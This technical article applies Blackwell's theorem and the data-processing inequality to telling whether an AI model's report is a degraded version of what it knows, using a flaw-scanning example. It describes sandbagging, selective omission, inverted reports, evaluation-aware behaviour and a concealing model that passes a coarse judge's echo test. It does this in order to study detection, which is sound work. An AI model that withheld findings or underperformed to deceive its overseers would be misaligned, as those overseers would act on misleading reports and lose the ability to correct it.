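# Detecting when an AI's report is a degraded version of what it knows

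## What it means for a report to say less than the model knows

Companies and governments now give AI models work that nobody fully checks, such as searching code for security flaws, reviewing research and grading other models. The overseer, the person who answers for the result, sees the model's report but not the information the model had when it wrote it, and sometimes the report contains less. A model may deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also leave findings out of a summary in which every sentence is true, which is called selective reporting. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of a code scanner that hides vulnerabilities so it can exploit them later, and notes that a poor scan could equally come from a model that has lost the ability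 to find them.

Without an exact definition of "less information", an overseer will accuse weak models of concealing what they know and miss models that are doing so. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell made the idea exact by working out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. A related result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, describes how processing a signal affects the information it carries.

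### A program with or without a flaw

Suppose a program is equally likely to contain a flaw or not. Whether it contains one is the *state*. A model inspects the program and reaches a private verdict, which is right 90% of the time whether or not the program is flawed. This verdict is the model's *internal signal*, the information about the state that it holds and could use in answering. The model then gives the overseer a *report*, which is right only 70% of the time.

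A *channel* is a table giving the probability of each signal or report in each state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an open lecture for economists, writes such tables as matrices with one row per state, each row summing to one. With "flaw" first and "no flaw" second, in rows and columns alike, the signal has the channel $\mu$ and the report the channel $\nu$:

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nu = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

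These are facts about behaviour over many programs. A single mistaken all-clear does not prove that the model withheld what it knew, because a model that is right 90% of the time still makes mistakes.

How might a 90% verdict turn into a 70% report? The model could report its verdict three times in four and the opposite one time in four, at random. The report is then right when the verdict was right and the model kept it (0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675), or when the verdict was wrong and the model flipped it (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025), which makes 0.70. In matrix form:

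$$\nu = \mu Q, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

When such a $Q$ exists, $\nu$ is a *garbling* of $\mu$: we can produce the output of $\nu$ by processing the output of $\mu$, possibly with added randomness, without using any further information about the state.

QuantEcon gives each symmetric two-state table a quality $\theta$ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The table's accuracy is $(1+\theta)/2$, and qualities multiply when one table follows another. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to $\theta = 0.8$ and 70% to $\theta = 0.4$, so a table with $\theta = 0.5$, which is the 25% flip, turns the 90% verdict into the 70% report. Reversing that step would take $\theta = 2$, a table with entries of 1.5 and −0.5. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so no such table exists, and an overseer who has only the 70% report cannot rebuild the 90% verdict.

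### Counting the loss in bits

Before anyone inspects the program, the overseer's uncertainty is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If the chance of a flaw is $p$, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing a signal reduces uncertainty, which here starts at 1 bit. After the model's verdict, the chance of a flaw is either 90% or 10%. Both leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the verdict carries 0.53 bits of information. After the report, the chance is either 70% or 30%, which leaves 0.88 bits, so the report carries 0.12. The report is twenty percentage points less accurate than the verdict and loses more than three quarters of its information.

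The data-processing inequality rules out a change in the other direction. Write $S$ for the state, $X$ for the signal and $R$ for the report, and suppose the report depends on the state only through the signal, so that the three form a chain $S \to X \to R$. Then

$$I(S;R) \le I(S;X)$$

The proof uses two expressions for the information that $X$ and $R$ together give about $S$. The first is $I(S;X)$, because the report adds no information about $S$ once the signal is known. The second is $I(S;R) + I(S;X\mid R)$, where the last term is the information the signal would still add after the report. That term is never negative, and it is exactly the information lost. In the example it is 0.41 bits, which is how much the overseer would still learn, on average, from seeing the verdict after reading the report.

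The chain is an assumption that can fail. If the model runs the program in a debugger after forming its verdict, the report may contain more information than the verdict did. The inequality then holds only if we count the debugger's output as part of the signal.

Mutual information doesn't account for the work of figuring something out. The source code often settles whether the flaw exists, in which case the file contains the full bit, and the overseer may already have that file open. The model contributes its interpretation of the code. So the internal signal has to be the verdict the model has reached, or could reach in answering, rather than the code itself. The theory does not yet handle this well. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) extends the inequality to decision-makers who must obey constraints such as fairness, but leaves limits on computation to future work.

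### Blackwell's theorem

An overseer usually wants a report to help with a decision, and the number of bits it carries is only a rough guide to how useful it is for that. Suppose releasing a sound program is worth 1, releasing a flawed one is worth −4, and holding a program back is worth 0. Releasing is then better than holding back only if the chance of a flaw is below 20%. An overseer who sees the model's verdict releases the program whenever the verdict is "no flaw", which happens half the time. This gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average per release, or 0.25 per program inspected. With the 70% report, the chance of a flaw never falls below 30%, so the overseer never releases anything and the report's 0.12 bits have no value for this decision.

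An overseer with other stakes would lose a different amount. Blackwell's theorem concerns all of them at once. Let $p$ be the overseer's prior odds and $u(a,s)$ the payoff from action $a$ in state $s$. The best average payoff available with channel $\mu$ is

$$V(\mu; p, u) = \sum_x \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,\mu(x\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

and the theorem is the equivalence

$$\nu = \mu Q \text{ for some } Q \iff V(\mu;p,u) \ge V(\nu;p,u) \text{ for every } p \text{ and } u$$

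In words, one channel is a garbling of another exactly when no decision-maker, whatever their goals, does better with it.

Left to right is easy, and van Rooyen's proof takes a line. Whoever holds the signal can add the noise themselves and then follow any rule they would have used on the report, so the signal offers every option the report does. The other direction is the surprising one, and QuantEcon sketches it with a separating-hyperplane argument. Turned around, it means that if no garbling leads from $\mu$ to $\nu$, some set of payoffs exists under which a decision-maker would rather have $\nu$. A claim that a report is a degraded copy of a signal is therefore a strong claim, which a single counterexample can sink. (Whether a suitable $Q$ exists is a matter of computation.)

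The *Blackwell order* puts $\mu$ above $\nu$ when $\nu$ is a garbling of $\mu$. In that case $\mu$ always carries at least as many bits of information as $\nu$, but carrying more bits does not guarantee a higher place in the order. For this reason, *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calls Blackwell's theorem in some sense stronger than the data-processing inequality.

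### When the loss is in the silences

The same model, with the same 90% verdict, might instead never contradict that verdict. It would mention a flaw in half the cases where it suspects one and stay silent in all other cases.

The model now gives a warning for 45% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones. Nine in ten warnings still point to a real flaw, so an overseer who checks only the warnings against the code will find the model as accurate as an honest one, which would mention every flaw it suspected. But a program with no warning now has a 37% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% under the honest model. The report as a whole carries 0.17 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for the honest model's report.

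An overseer who guesses from either the selective report or the randomly flipped one will be right 70% of the time. The selective report carries more bits of information, but neither report is a garbling of the other, and overseers can disagree about which to prefer. An overseer who halts a release only when a flaw is at least 80% likely can act on the selective model's warnings but never on the flipped report. One who releases only when the chance of a flaw is under a third can act on the flipped report's all-clear, which leaves a 30% chance of a flaw, but not on the selective model's silence, which leaves a 37% chance. Both reports are garblings of the verdict, but no single number ranks them for every overseer.

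Researchers test for omission much less than for falsehood. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that all of them test for fabrication and 18% test for omission. They attribute the difference to the fact that testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have said. In the flaw example, the internal signal supplies that specification, but in practice the overseer does not have it.

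### Lying is something else

A model that always reports the opposite of its verdict is wrong 90% of the time, but its reports still contain all the information in its verdicts. An overseer who knows the rule can reverse each report to recover the original verdict and its 0.53 bits of information. An overseer who doesn't know the rule will make terrible decisions, though a few dozen programs with known answers would expose the inversion. If the model instead tossed a fair coin for each program to decide whether to invert its verdict, its reports would carry zero bits, because the overseer couldn't predict which ones to reverse.

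| What the model does with its 90% verdict | Reports a flaw in a flawed program | Reports a flaw in a sound program | Chance of a flaw after such a report | Chance of a flaw otherwise | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes it on | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Flips it one time in four | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Mentions half the suspected flaws | 45% | 5% | 90% | 37% | 0.17 |
| Always inverts it | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |

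*Withholding* means reporting less than the internal signal supports, for whatever reason. It can involve lies, as with the random flips, or none, as with the selective model. The economics paper *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) similarly treats opacity, which it models as a choice of garbling, as separate from misreporting.

A model can also withhold information without deceiving anyone. If it openly refuses to answer any question about a program, it withholds everything but leaves nobody with a false belief. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) count withholding as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression, and they excuse ordinary mistakes. These rules are sensible for assigning blame but too narrow for an overseer about to release a program, because a missing warning does the same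 harm whether or not the model meant to mislead.

### Weak models and failed recall

Suppose a second model, the *honestly weak model*, has a private verdict that is right only 70% of the time and reports it faithfully. Its report has the channel $\nu$, identical in every cell to that of the *concealing model*, which flips a better verdict one time in four. The two models differ only in what happens before the report. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that exact sandbagging cannot be detected from behaviour.

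There is a large middle ground between honest weakness and concealment, where a model has stored a fact but unintentionally fails to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in three small open models. For each of about 1,700 factual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and compared how well two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. One method used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained to read correctness from the model's internal activity. The probe did better by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

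Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without time to think. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored but had to answer all four questions for it to count as known. But thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were never stored.

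Failing to recall a fact is not withholding it, because the definition of the internal signal covers only what the model "could use in answering". If the model has stored a fact but cannot apply it to the question, the fact's absence from the report reflects a limit on the model's ability. If the model did apply the fact and the report omits it, the model has withheld it, perhaps only because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Whether a model can use a fact depends on the test conditions, since a fact it cannot recall in a quick answer may be available after a minute's thought. An overseer should therefore fix those conditions before alleging that the model withheld something.

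Information can be missing from a report because the model never acquired it, could not retrieve it, or did not pass it on. The data-processing inequality applies at each of these steps, and the report reflects only the total loss. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information, may have mixed evidence and a trained habit of agreeing, or may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, and the user sees the same sentence in each case.

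### Where the question came from

Alex Flint brought the Blackwell order into AI alignment in *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of posts on a researchers' forum. Flint asked what it means physically for knowledge to build up inside a system, with the practical aim of finding out what a machine knows without having to trust its answers. A robot vacuum cleaner that had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology would be alarming, more so than one that had only recorded hours of human conversation, even though the recordings might contain just as much information. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two robots. Flint hoped that a measure based on usefulness might, but concluded that Blackwell's helped only a little. One difficulty is that the order counts every conceivable goal, and any piece of information is useful for some goal.

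*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), the paper reviewed in Flint's post, warns that one source can rank below another on a coarse question but not on a finer version of it. For example, the same two sources may rank differently on whether a program has a flaw than on which flaw it has. This matters more for overseers than for theorists of knowledge, and it means that a claim that a report is degraded has to specify the question it refers to.

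The UK AI Security Institute approached the subject from economics. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of open problems for its Alignment Project, the institute asks what information increasingly strategic models will choose to reveal, and whether overseers can design mechanisms that improve disclosure. One problem assumes that the model is trying to deceive, and asks whether limiting the form of its messages could increase the amount of information it is in the model's interest to send. The project launched in July 2025. Its first 60 grants, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues for work on mechanism and information design.

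## How to check whether one source of information is a degraded copy of another

Suppose for now that the overseer knows both the channel from the state to the model's internal signal and the channel from the state to its report, each written as a table of probabilities. In practice the overseer doesn't have the table for the internal signal, a problem covered in the next section. But an accusation of withholding usually rests on a guess at that table, and the checks below show what follows from the guess and which reports would refute it.

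### Solving for the garbling

Let $x$ run over the values of the signal and $y$ over the possible reports. The garbling table $Q$, whose entry $Q(x,y)$ is the probability of report $y$ after signal $x$, has to satisfy

$$Q(x,y)\ge 0, \qquad \sum_y Q(x,y)=1 \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \sum_x \mu(x\mid s)\,Q(x,y)=\nu(y\mid s)\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } y$$

Every condition is linear in the unknown entries of $Q$, so finding $Q$ is a linear program with nothing to maximise. Standard software either finds a suitable table or proves that none exists. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* notes that the computation is easy when the lists of signals and reports are finite.

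The flaw example is small enough to solve by hand. Let $a$ be the chance that the model reports a flaw after the verdict "flaw", and $b$ the chance that it does so after the verdict "no flaw". The verdict is right 90% of the time and the report 70%, so

$$0.9a+0.1b=0.7, \qquad 0.1a+0.9b=0.3$$

Adding the equations gives $a+b=1$ and subtracting them gives $a-b=0.5$. So $a=0.75$ and $b=0.25$, which is the random flip of one verdict in four.

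When the search finds no way to garble the signal into the report, Blackwell's theorem guarantees that there is a decision for which the report is more useful than the signal. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this with a game between a garbler and a chooser. The garbler picks a way of garbling the signal. The chooser picks a rule for acting on the report, including the loss from each action in each state, and wins whatever extra loss the rule incurs when it is applied to the garbled signal instead of the report. The garbler can hold the winnings to zero if an exact garbling exists. Otherwise, the chooser has a rule that wins against every garbling. Anyone who disputes that a report is a degraded copy can therefore ask for this rule and check its losses directly.

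An overseer who produced one source by processing the other doesn't need to search for a garbling that links them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make this point about groups of language models in *Multi-agent decision making*. A majority vote is a function of what the members privately know, so it is a garbling of their pooled information, and the same is true of any other voting rule.

### Likelihood ratios when there are two states

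With two states, a shortcut is to compute each signal's *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability in flawed programs divided by its probability in sound ones. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the verdict "flaw" and 1/9 for "no flaw". For the 70% report, the ratios are 7/3 and 3/7.

Garbling can only average these ratios. Of 100 sound programs, 10 get the verdict "flaw", and the model passes on 7.5 of those verdicts. The other 90 get "no flaw", and the model flips 22.5 of them. So of the 30 sound programs that the model reports as flawed, a quarter had the verdict "flaw" and three quarters did not. The report's ratio is the average of the verdict's ratios with those shares as weights:

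$$\tfrac14\times 9+\tfrac34\times\tfrac19=\tfrac73$$

An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so no garbling of this verdict can have a ratio above 9 or below 1/9. When the signal has only two values, any report whose ratios all lie within that range is a garbling of it, because each ratio fixes one pair of shares, and the shares determine $Q$. In that case, an overseer can tell whether a report is a garbling by checking its most extreme ratios.

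The selective model, which mentions half of the flaws it suspects, has ratios of 9 for a warning and 0.58 for silence. Both lie within the verdict's range, with 9 exactly at the edge. The selective model's range overlaps the flipped report's, but neither contains the other, so those two reports are unranked.

When a signal has three or more values, a report's ratios can lie within the signal's range even though the report is not a garbling of it. Suppose a hesitant model gives a verdict on half of all programs, with 90% accuracy, and no verdict on the rest. Its ratios are 9, 1 and 1/9. A report that is right 75% of the time has ratios of 3 and 1/3, which are inside that range. But guessing from the hesitant signal succeeds only 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time, because the extreme ratios occur too rarely. No processing can raise that to 75%, so the report cannot be a garbling of the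 hesitant signal.

For this case Börgers gives a complete two-state test. Start from even odds, let $F(u)$ be the probability that the overseer, having seen the signal, puts the chance of a flaw at $u$ or less, and require

$$\int_0^t F_\mu(u)\,du \;\ge\; \int_0^t F_\nu(u)\,du \quad\text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The integral up to $t$ is the average of $t$ minus the chance of a flaw, counted as zero when that chance is above $t$. This is the gain of an overseer who releases programs only when the chance of a flaw is below $t$. A very cautious overseer, with $t=0.2$, gains 0.025 from the hesitant signal and nothing from the 75% report. An overseer with even stakes, with $t=0.5$, gains 0.10 from the hesitant signal and 0.125 from the report. Neither source ranks above the other, because each is better for one of these overseers.

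### Three or more states

Choices between two actions are enough to rank channels when there are only two states, but not when there are more. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) explains that, with more than two states, one channel can do at least as well as another in every choice between two actions and still do worse in a choice among more actions.

The likelihood-ratio shortcut does have an extension. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, proves one for a signal with as many values as there are states. Suppose a program may be sound, have a memory flaw or have an access flaw, and the model's verdict names the right case 80% of the time and each wrong case 10% of the time. Every verdict now has two likelihood ratios, one for each kind of flaw against the sound case, so we can plot it as a point. "Sound" sits at (1/8, 1/8), "memory flaw" at (8, 1)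 and "access flaw" at (1, 8), and the three points form a triangle. Liu's theorem is that a report is a garbling of the verdict exactly when all of its points lie in the triangle. With four states the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the general name for the shape is a simplex. (The points must not be degenerate. Three points on one line, for instance, make no triangle.)

The proof uses the same shares as before. If a garbling exists, each report's point is an average of the corners, weighted by how often each verdict lay behind that report among sound programs. Averages of corners lie inside the triangle. For the other direction, a point $y$ inside the triangle is an average of the corners with exactly one set of weights $\lambda_x(y)$, and Liu builds the garbling from them:

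$$Q(x,y)=\frac{\nu(y\mid \text{sound})\,\lambda_x(y)}{\mu(x\mid \text{sound})}$$

We still need to show that the rows of $Q$ sum to one. Among sound programs, every likelihood ratio averages to 1, for both the verdict and the report. Because the weights are unique, the average weight on each corner must then equal the probability of the corresponding verdict, so each row sums to one.

Suppose a report flags 60% of programs with either kind of flaw and 10% of sound ones, without naming the kind. A flag has coordinates (6, 6), which sum to 12. Points on the edge joining the two flaw verdicts have coordinates that sum to 9, so the flag lies outside the triangle, and any $Q$ that produced it would contain a negative probability. The report is therefore not a degraded copy of the verdict. With false alarms at 10%, an overseer using the verdict can catch 80% of memory flaws or 80% of access flaws,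 but only 45% of each if the overseer wants to catch both equally often, compared with 60% of each using the report. The report still passes if we test the states two at a time, so an audit that checked for each kind of flaw separately would miss the problem.

Signals with more values than there are states fall outside the theorem, and for them the overseer goes back to the linear program.

### Fewer bits without a garbling

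A report can carry far less information than the verdict without being a degraded copy of it, so comparing bits is not enough. Suppose a report flags 30% of flawed programs and 1% of sound ones. It carries about 0.14 bits, against 0.53 for the 90% verdict. But a flag has a likelihood ratio of 30, and no garbling of the verdict can produce a ratio above 9.

Some overseers would want this report more than the verdict. After a flag from the report, the chance of a flaw is 97%, while the verdict never raises it above 90%. An overseer who gains 1 by recalling a flawed program and loses 19 by recalling a sound one benefits from a recall only when the chance of a flaw is above 95%. This overseer would never recall a program based on the verdict, but recalling the programs the report flags would gain an average of 0.15 per program inspected and lose 0.095, for a net gain of 0.055.

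If a model thought to have only the 90% verdict produces such a report, it must have more information than that. It may have run the program as well as read it. A more mundane explanation is that "right 90% of the time" lumps together verdicts of different strength. For example, the verdict "flaw" might combine a confident kind, which occurs in 30% of flawed programs and 1% of sound ones, with a doubtful kind, which occurs in 60% and 9%. Together these give the original 90% and 10%, so the overseer's description of the signal was accurate but too coarse. The report is then a garbling of the finer signal, because it passes on the confident findings and drops the doubtful ones. So a failed test doesn't show that the model is reporting everything it knows, and in this example it is leaving out two thirds of the flaws it suspects.

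### When the tables are estimates

Real tables are estimated from counts, and small sampling errors can make an exact test give the wrong answer. The selective model flags 45% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of exactly 9. Suppose an overseer tries it on 200 programs of each kind and sees the expected 90 correct flags but, by chance, 9 false alarms instead of 10. The measured ratio is then 10, and the exact test wrongly rules out that the report comes from the verdict.

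A better question is how far the report lies from the nearest garbling. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced the usual measure, the *deficiency*:

$$\delta(\mu,\nu)=\min_Q\,\max_s\;\frac12\sum_y\Big|\sum_x\mu(x\mid s)\,Q(x,y)-\nu(y\mid s)\Big|$$

We find the best imitation of the report that uses only the signal, then measure its error in the state where the imitation is worst. This is also a linear program, and the error is zero exactly when the report is a garbling of the signal.

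For the report with the ratio of 30, the best imitation flags a fraction $a$ of the programs with the verdict "flaw" and none of the others. It flags $0.9a$ of flawed programs, compared with 0.30 for the report, and $0.1a$ of sound ones, compared with 0.01. The two errors are equal at $a=0.31$, where each is 0.021. In the unlucky count for the selective model, the deficiency is 0.0045, far below the sampling error of 0.015 in the false-alarm rate.

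Wang (2026) shows in *Complementary Information Sources* that the deficiency equals the most that any decision-maker could lose by having the signal instead of the report, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. In our example, an overseer loses exactly 0.021 if they believe that nine programs in ten are sound and score 1 for each program classified correctly. They expect to score 0.921 by following the report and 0.900 by following the verdict, which is no better than calling every program sound. The earlier overseer gained 0.055 from the report, but their payoffs had a range of 20, so the loss from having only the verdict was less than 0.003 of that range. Because the deficiency limits the loss only relative to the range of payoffs, a small deficiency can still allow a large absolute loss when the stakes are very large.

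Imitating the verdict from the report, rather than the report from the verdict, leaves a much larger error of 0.31. So although the two are unranked, the verdict comes within about two percentage points of doing everything the report can do, while the report falls far short of the verdict. I expect most disputes over unranked channels to be settled in practice by a similarly large difference between the two errors.

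The errors in the tables determine how large a deficiency must be before it counts. If each row of the signal's table is off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and each row of the report's by at most $\varepsilon_2$, measured by the same half-sum, the true deficiency is at least the measured one minus $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$, because processing cannot widen the gap between two distributions. A sharper test uses the overseer who loses most. With 400 flawed and 400 sound programs, that overseer's score of 0.921 has a standard error of about 0.005, so it is about four standard errors above the 0.900 that the assumed verdict allows. The scoring rule has to come from other data, since tuning it to these 800 programs would inflate the report's score.

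Several alternatives measure the distance differently:

- QuantEcon searches for the $Q$ with the smallest squared error. In its example, the best attempt to rebuild a three-valued signal from a two-valued garbling of it misses by 0.14, a number with no direct reading in payoffs.
- *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) describes a deficiency weighted by a fixed prior, which suits an overseer who knows how common flaws are.
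- *Weighted Garbling* (2024) relaxes the definition of garbling itself and computes the size of the relaxation by linear programming.

*Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) develops a bootstrap test that accounts for sampling error by resampling the data to estimate how large a violation chance alone would produce. The paper deals with players in games, a harder setting than a single overseer reading a report.

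### Several looks at the same program

So far the overseer has seen one report per program. If a signal is a garbling of another for one look, it remains so for any number of independent looks, because the same noise can be added to each look. But a signal can be a garbling of another over several looks without being one for a single look. For example, the hesitant signal and the 75% report are unranked after one look. A second look raises the accuracy of a guess from the hesitant signal to 80%, since it often supplies a verdict where the first look gave none. Two 75% reports either agree or cancel out, so accuracy stays at 75%. Checking every threshold shows that the hesitant signal is better for all overseers after two looks, and it stays better for any larger number.

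Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when this happens with two states. They use the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with one member for each $t>0$ (the case $t=1$ is a limit):

$$R_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\log\sum_x \mu(x\mid 1)^t\,\mu(x\mid 0)^{1-t}$$

These divergences add up over independent looks, so a channel with a larger divergence for one look also has a larger one for any number of looks. Leaving aside ties in the most extreme likelihood ratios, one channel dominates another after enough looks exactly when all its divergences are larger, with the states taken in either order. Before then, a ranking can appear and disappear as looks are added, and Mu and colleagues give a pair that is ranked at two looks but not at three. As $t$ grows, $R_t$ approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood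 ratio, so no number of looks will make the report with the ratio of 30 a garbling of the 90% verdict.

Mu and colleagues conjectured that similar inequalities would be enough with three or more states. They aren't. Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, gives a three-state counterexample, and Liu gives another in which dominance fails at every number of looks. Liu's example concerns an AI agent that may be honest or may deviate from its instructions in one of two ways:

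| State | Monitor P, first reading | Monitor P, second reading | Monitor Q, first reading | Monitor Q, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deviation 1 | 20% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Deviation 2 | 80% | 20% | 73% | 27% |

Monitor P is worth less than monitor Q to some overseers, even though it separates every pair of states better and satisfies all the conjectured conditions. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and an overseer earns 2 for letting an honest agent continue and 1 for auditing a deviating one. Monitor P is worth 0.667 to this overseer and monitor Q 0.711. P's readings mostly distinguish one deviation from the other, which doesn't help the overseer decide whether to audit.

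However many looks each monitor takes, monitor Q's results are not a garbling of monitor P's. Each outcome can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two likelihood ratios against the honest state. For P, the two ratios multiply to 0.64 after one look and to $0.64^n$ after $n$ looks, so all its outcomes after $n$ looks lie on one hyperbola. The outcome in which Q gives its second reading $n$ times lies on the same hyperbola. Garbling averages P's points, and an average of different points on a hyperbola lies strictly above it, so a garbling could produce Q's outcome only from an outcome of P at the same point. That would require a power of 4 to equal $3^n$, which is impossible. Liu checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

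All these results assume that the looks are independent given the state. Ten runs of one model on one program share the model's blind spots, so an overseer who counts them as ten independent looks will overestimate how much information they provide.

### When the question is coarser than the decision

The order can also behave oddly when someone simplifies the state. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* contains an example that we can retell with programs. Some sound programs are in demand and others go unused, and two reports give either an all-clear or an alarm:

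| Program | Share of programs | Chance of an all-clear, report A | Chance of an all-clear, report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, unused | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sound, in demand | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Flawed | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Reports A and B each clear two thirds of sound programs and no flawed ones, so they are equally informative about whether a program is flawed. Report A carries no other information. Report B also helps distinguish unused programs from the rest, and it carries 0.66 bits about the three-way state, compared with 0.31 for A. B therefore seems to be at least as good for everyone.

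Now suppose an overseer gains 1 by releasing a sound program that people want, gains 1 by holding back a flawed one, and doesn't care about programs that nobody wants. With report A, the overseer gains 1/2 on average by releasing programs that get an all-clear and holding back those that get an alarm. With report B, the best rule gains only 3/8 on average, because B gives most of its all-clears to programs that nobody wants and raises alarms over most of the programs that people want.

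The paper describes this as a paradox. One reply, in the discussion of Flint's review, was that the two comparisons concern different decision problems. The reports are equally useful to every overseer whose payoffs depend only on whether the program is flawed. This overseer's payoffs also depend on demand, so that equivalence doesn't apply to the choice.

In the paper's second version of the puzzle, someone discards the information about whether a sound program is in demand, redraws that detail at random, and feeds the result to report B. The output has exactly the same channel as report A, so discarding detail seems to have improved the report. But a garbling acts on a report that already exists, whereas this operation changes the program before anyone inspects it, so an overseer holding report B can't carry it out. The puzzle compares two worlds that generate reports differently, and Blackwell's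 theorem allows an overseer to prefer one of them.

I find the reply convincing as logic, but the example still describes a mistake that an auditor could easily make.

An auditor who tests only for "flawed or not" would certify reports A and B as interchangeable, and the overseer who cares about demand would lose a quarter of the available value by picking B. The auditor can avoid this by first listing the payoffs, then describing the state in enough detail that every payoff depends on it.

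## Why reports alone cannot show withholding, and which added assumptions can

The checks in the previous section compare two tables, but an overseer can measure only the one for the report. The overseer can estimate that table as precisely as they want by running the model on enough programs with known answers. The other table describes the internal signal, which occurs before the report, and counting reports doesn't reveal it.

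### Every report is some model's honest report

For any report channel $\nu$, we can imagine a model whose internal signal has the same channel and which reports that signal unchanged. Then $\mu=\nu$, and $\nu=\mu Q$ holds with a garbling $Q$ that changes nothing. This model withholds nothing, so any report, however poor, could be the full and honest report of a model that knows exactly that much.

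In the flaw example, the honestly weak model sits at one end of a range of suspects. A model whose verdict is right with probability $a$, for any $a$ from 0.7 to 1, produces the 70% report if it flips its verdict with probability

$$f(a)=\frac{a-0.7}{2a-1}$$

The model whose verdict is right 70% of the time never flips it. A model that is right 80% of the time flips its verdict one time in six, one that is right 90% of the time flips one time in four, and one that always knows the answer flips three times in ten. All four produce the same table, so any sequence of reports is equally likely under each, and Bayes's rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An overseer who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of withholding will still think so after seeing reports on a million programs.

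Reports do establish a minimum for what the AI knows. By the data-processing inequality, the signal carries at least the 0.12 bits that the report carries. It could carry more, so a poor report doesn't prove that the AI is ignorant.

The argument still applies if we ask the model for more output. The model also writes its explanations, reasoning traces and answers to follow-up questions, so these only make the report longer, and some honest model would have written the same longer report. Ahmed Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* concludes that behaviour reveals concealment only relative to an assumption about what honest models look like.

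The honest model in this argument can be absurdly implausible. Suppose a scanner finds subtle memory flaws in every codebase except its own developer's. An honest model could have exactly that gap in its knowledge, but it's very unlikely. In practice, people catch withholding by noticing gaps like this. That inference relies on a belief about what honest ignorance looks like as well as on the reports, and whoever makes the accusation should state that belief so that others can test it.

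Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about whether a model shares its developers' aims. A finite set of tests identifies only a class of models that behave alike on those tests, and a model that recognises testing can behave differently when it isn't being tested. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to diverge when the prompt only implied it. Better-disguised tests would detect that model, but not the concealing model in the flaw example, which flips one verdict in four whether or not it is being tested.

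### What a sharp model can hide from a coarse evaluator

Mahran simplifies the problem by leaving out probabilities. Each agent, whether model or evaluator, sorts the possible inputs into classes. It can't tell apart two inputs in the same class, so it has to treat them identically. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

In the paper's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. The evaluator is a judge that reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten classes of two. In the *echo test*, the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from what it sent, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

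| Model | What it reads | What it replies | Echo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing model | Answer and reasoning | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes on all 20 |
| Honest peer of the judge | Answer only | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes on all 20 |
| Misreader | Answer only, taking 8 for 3 | The same reply to a 3 and an 8 | Fails on at least one of them |
| Sharp misreader | Answer and reasoning, taking 8 for 3 | The same reply to a valid 3 and a valid 8 | Fails on at least one of them |

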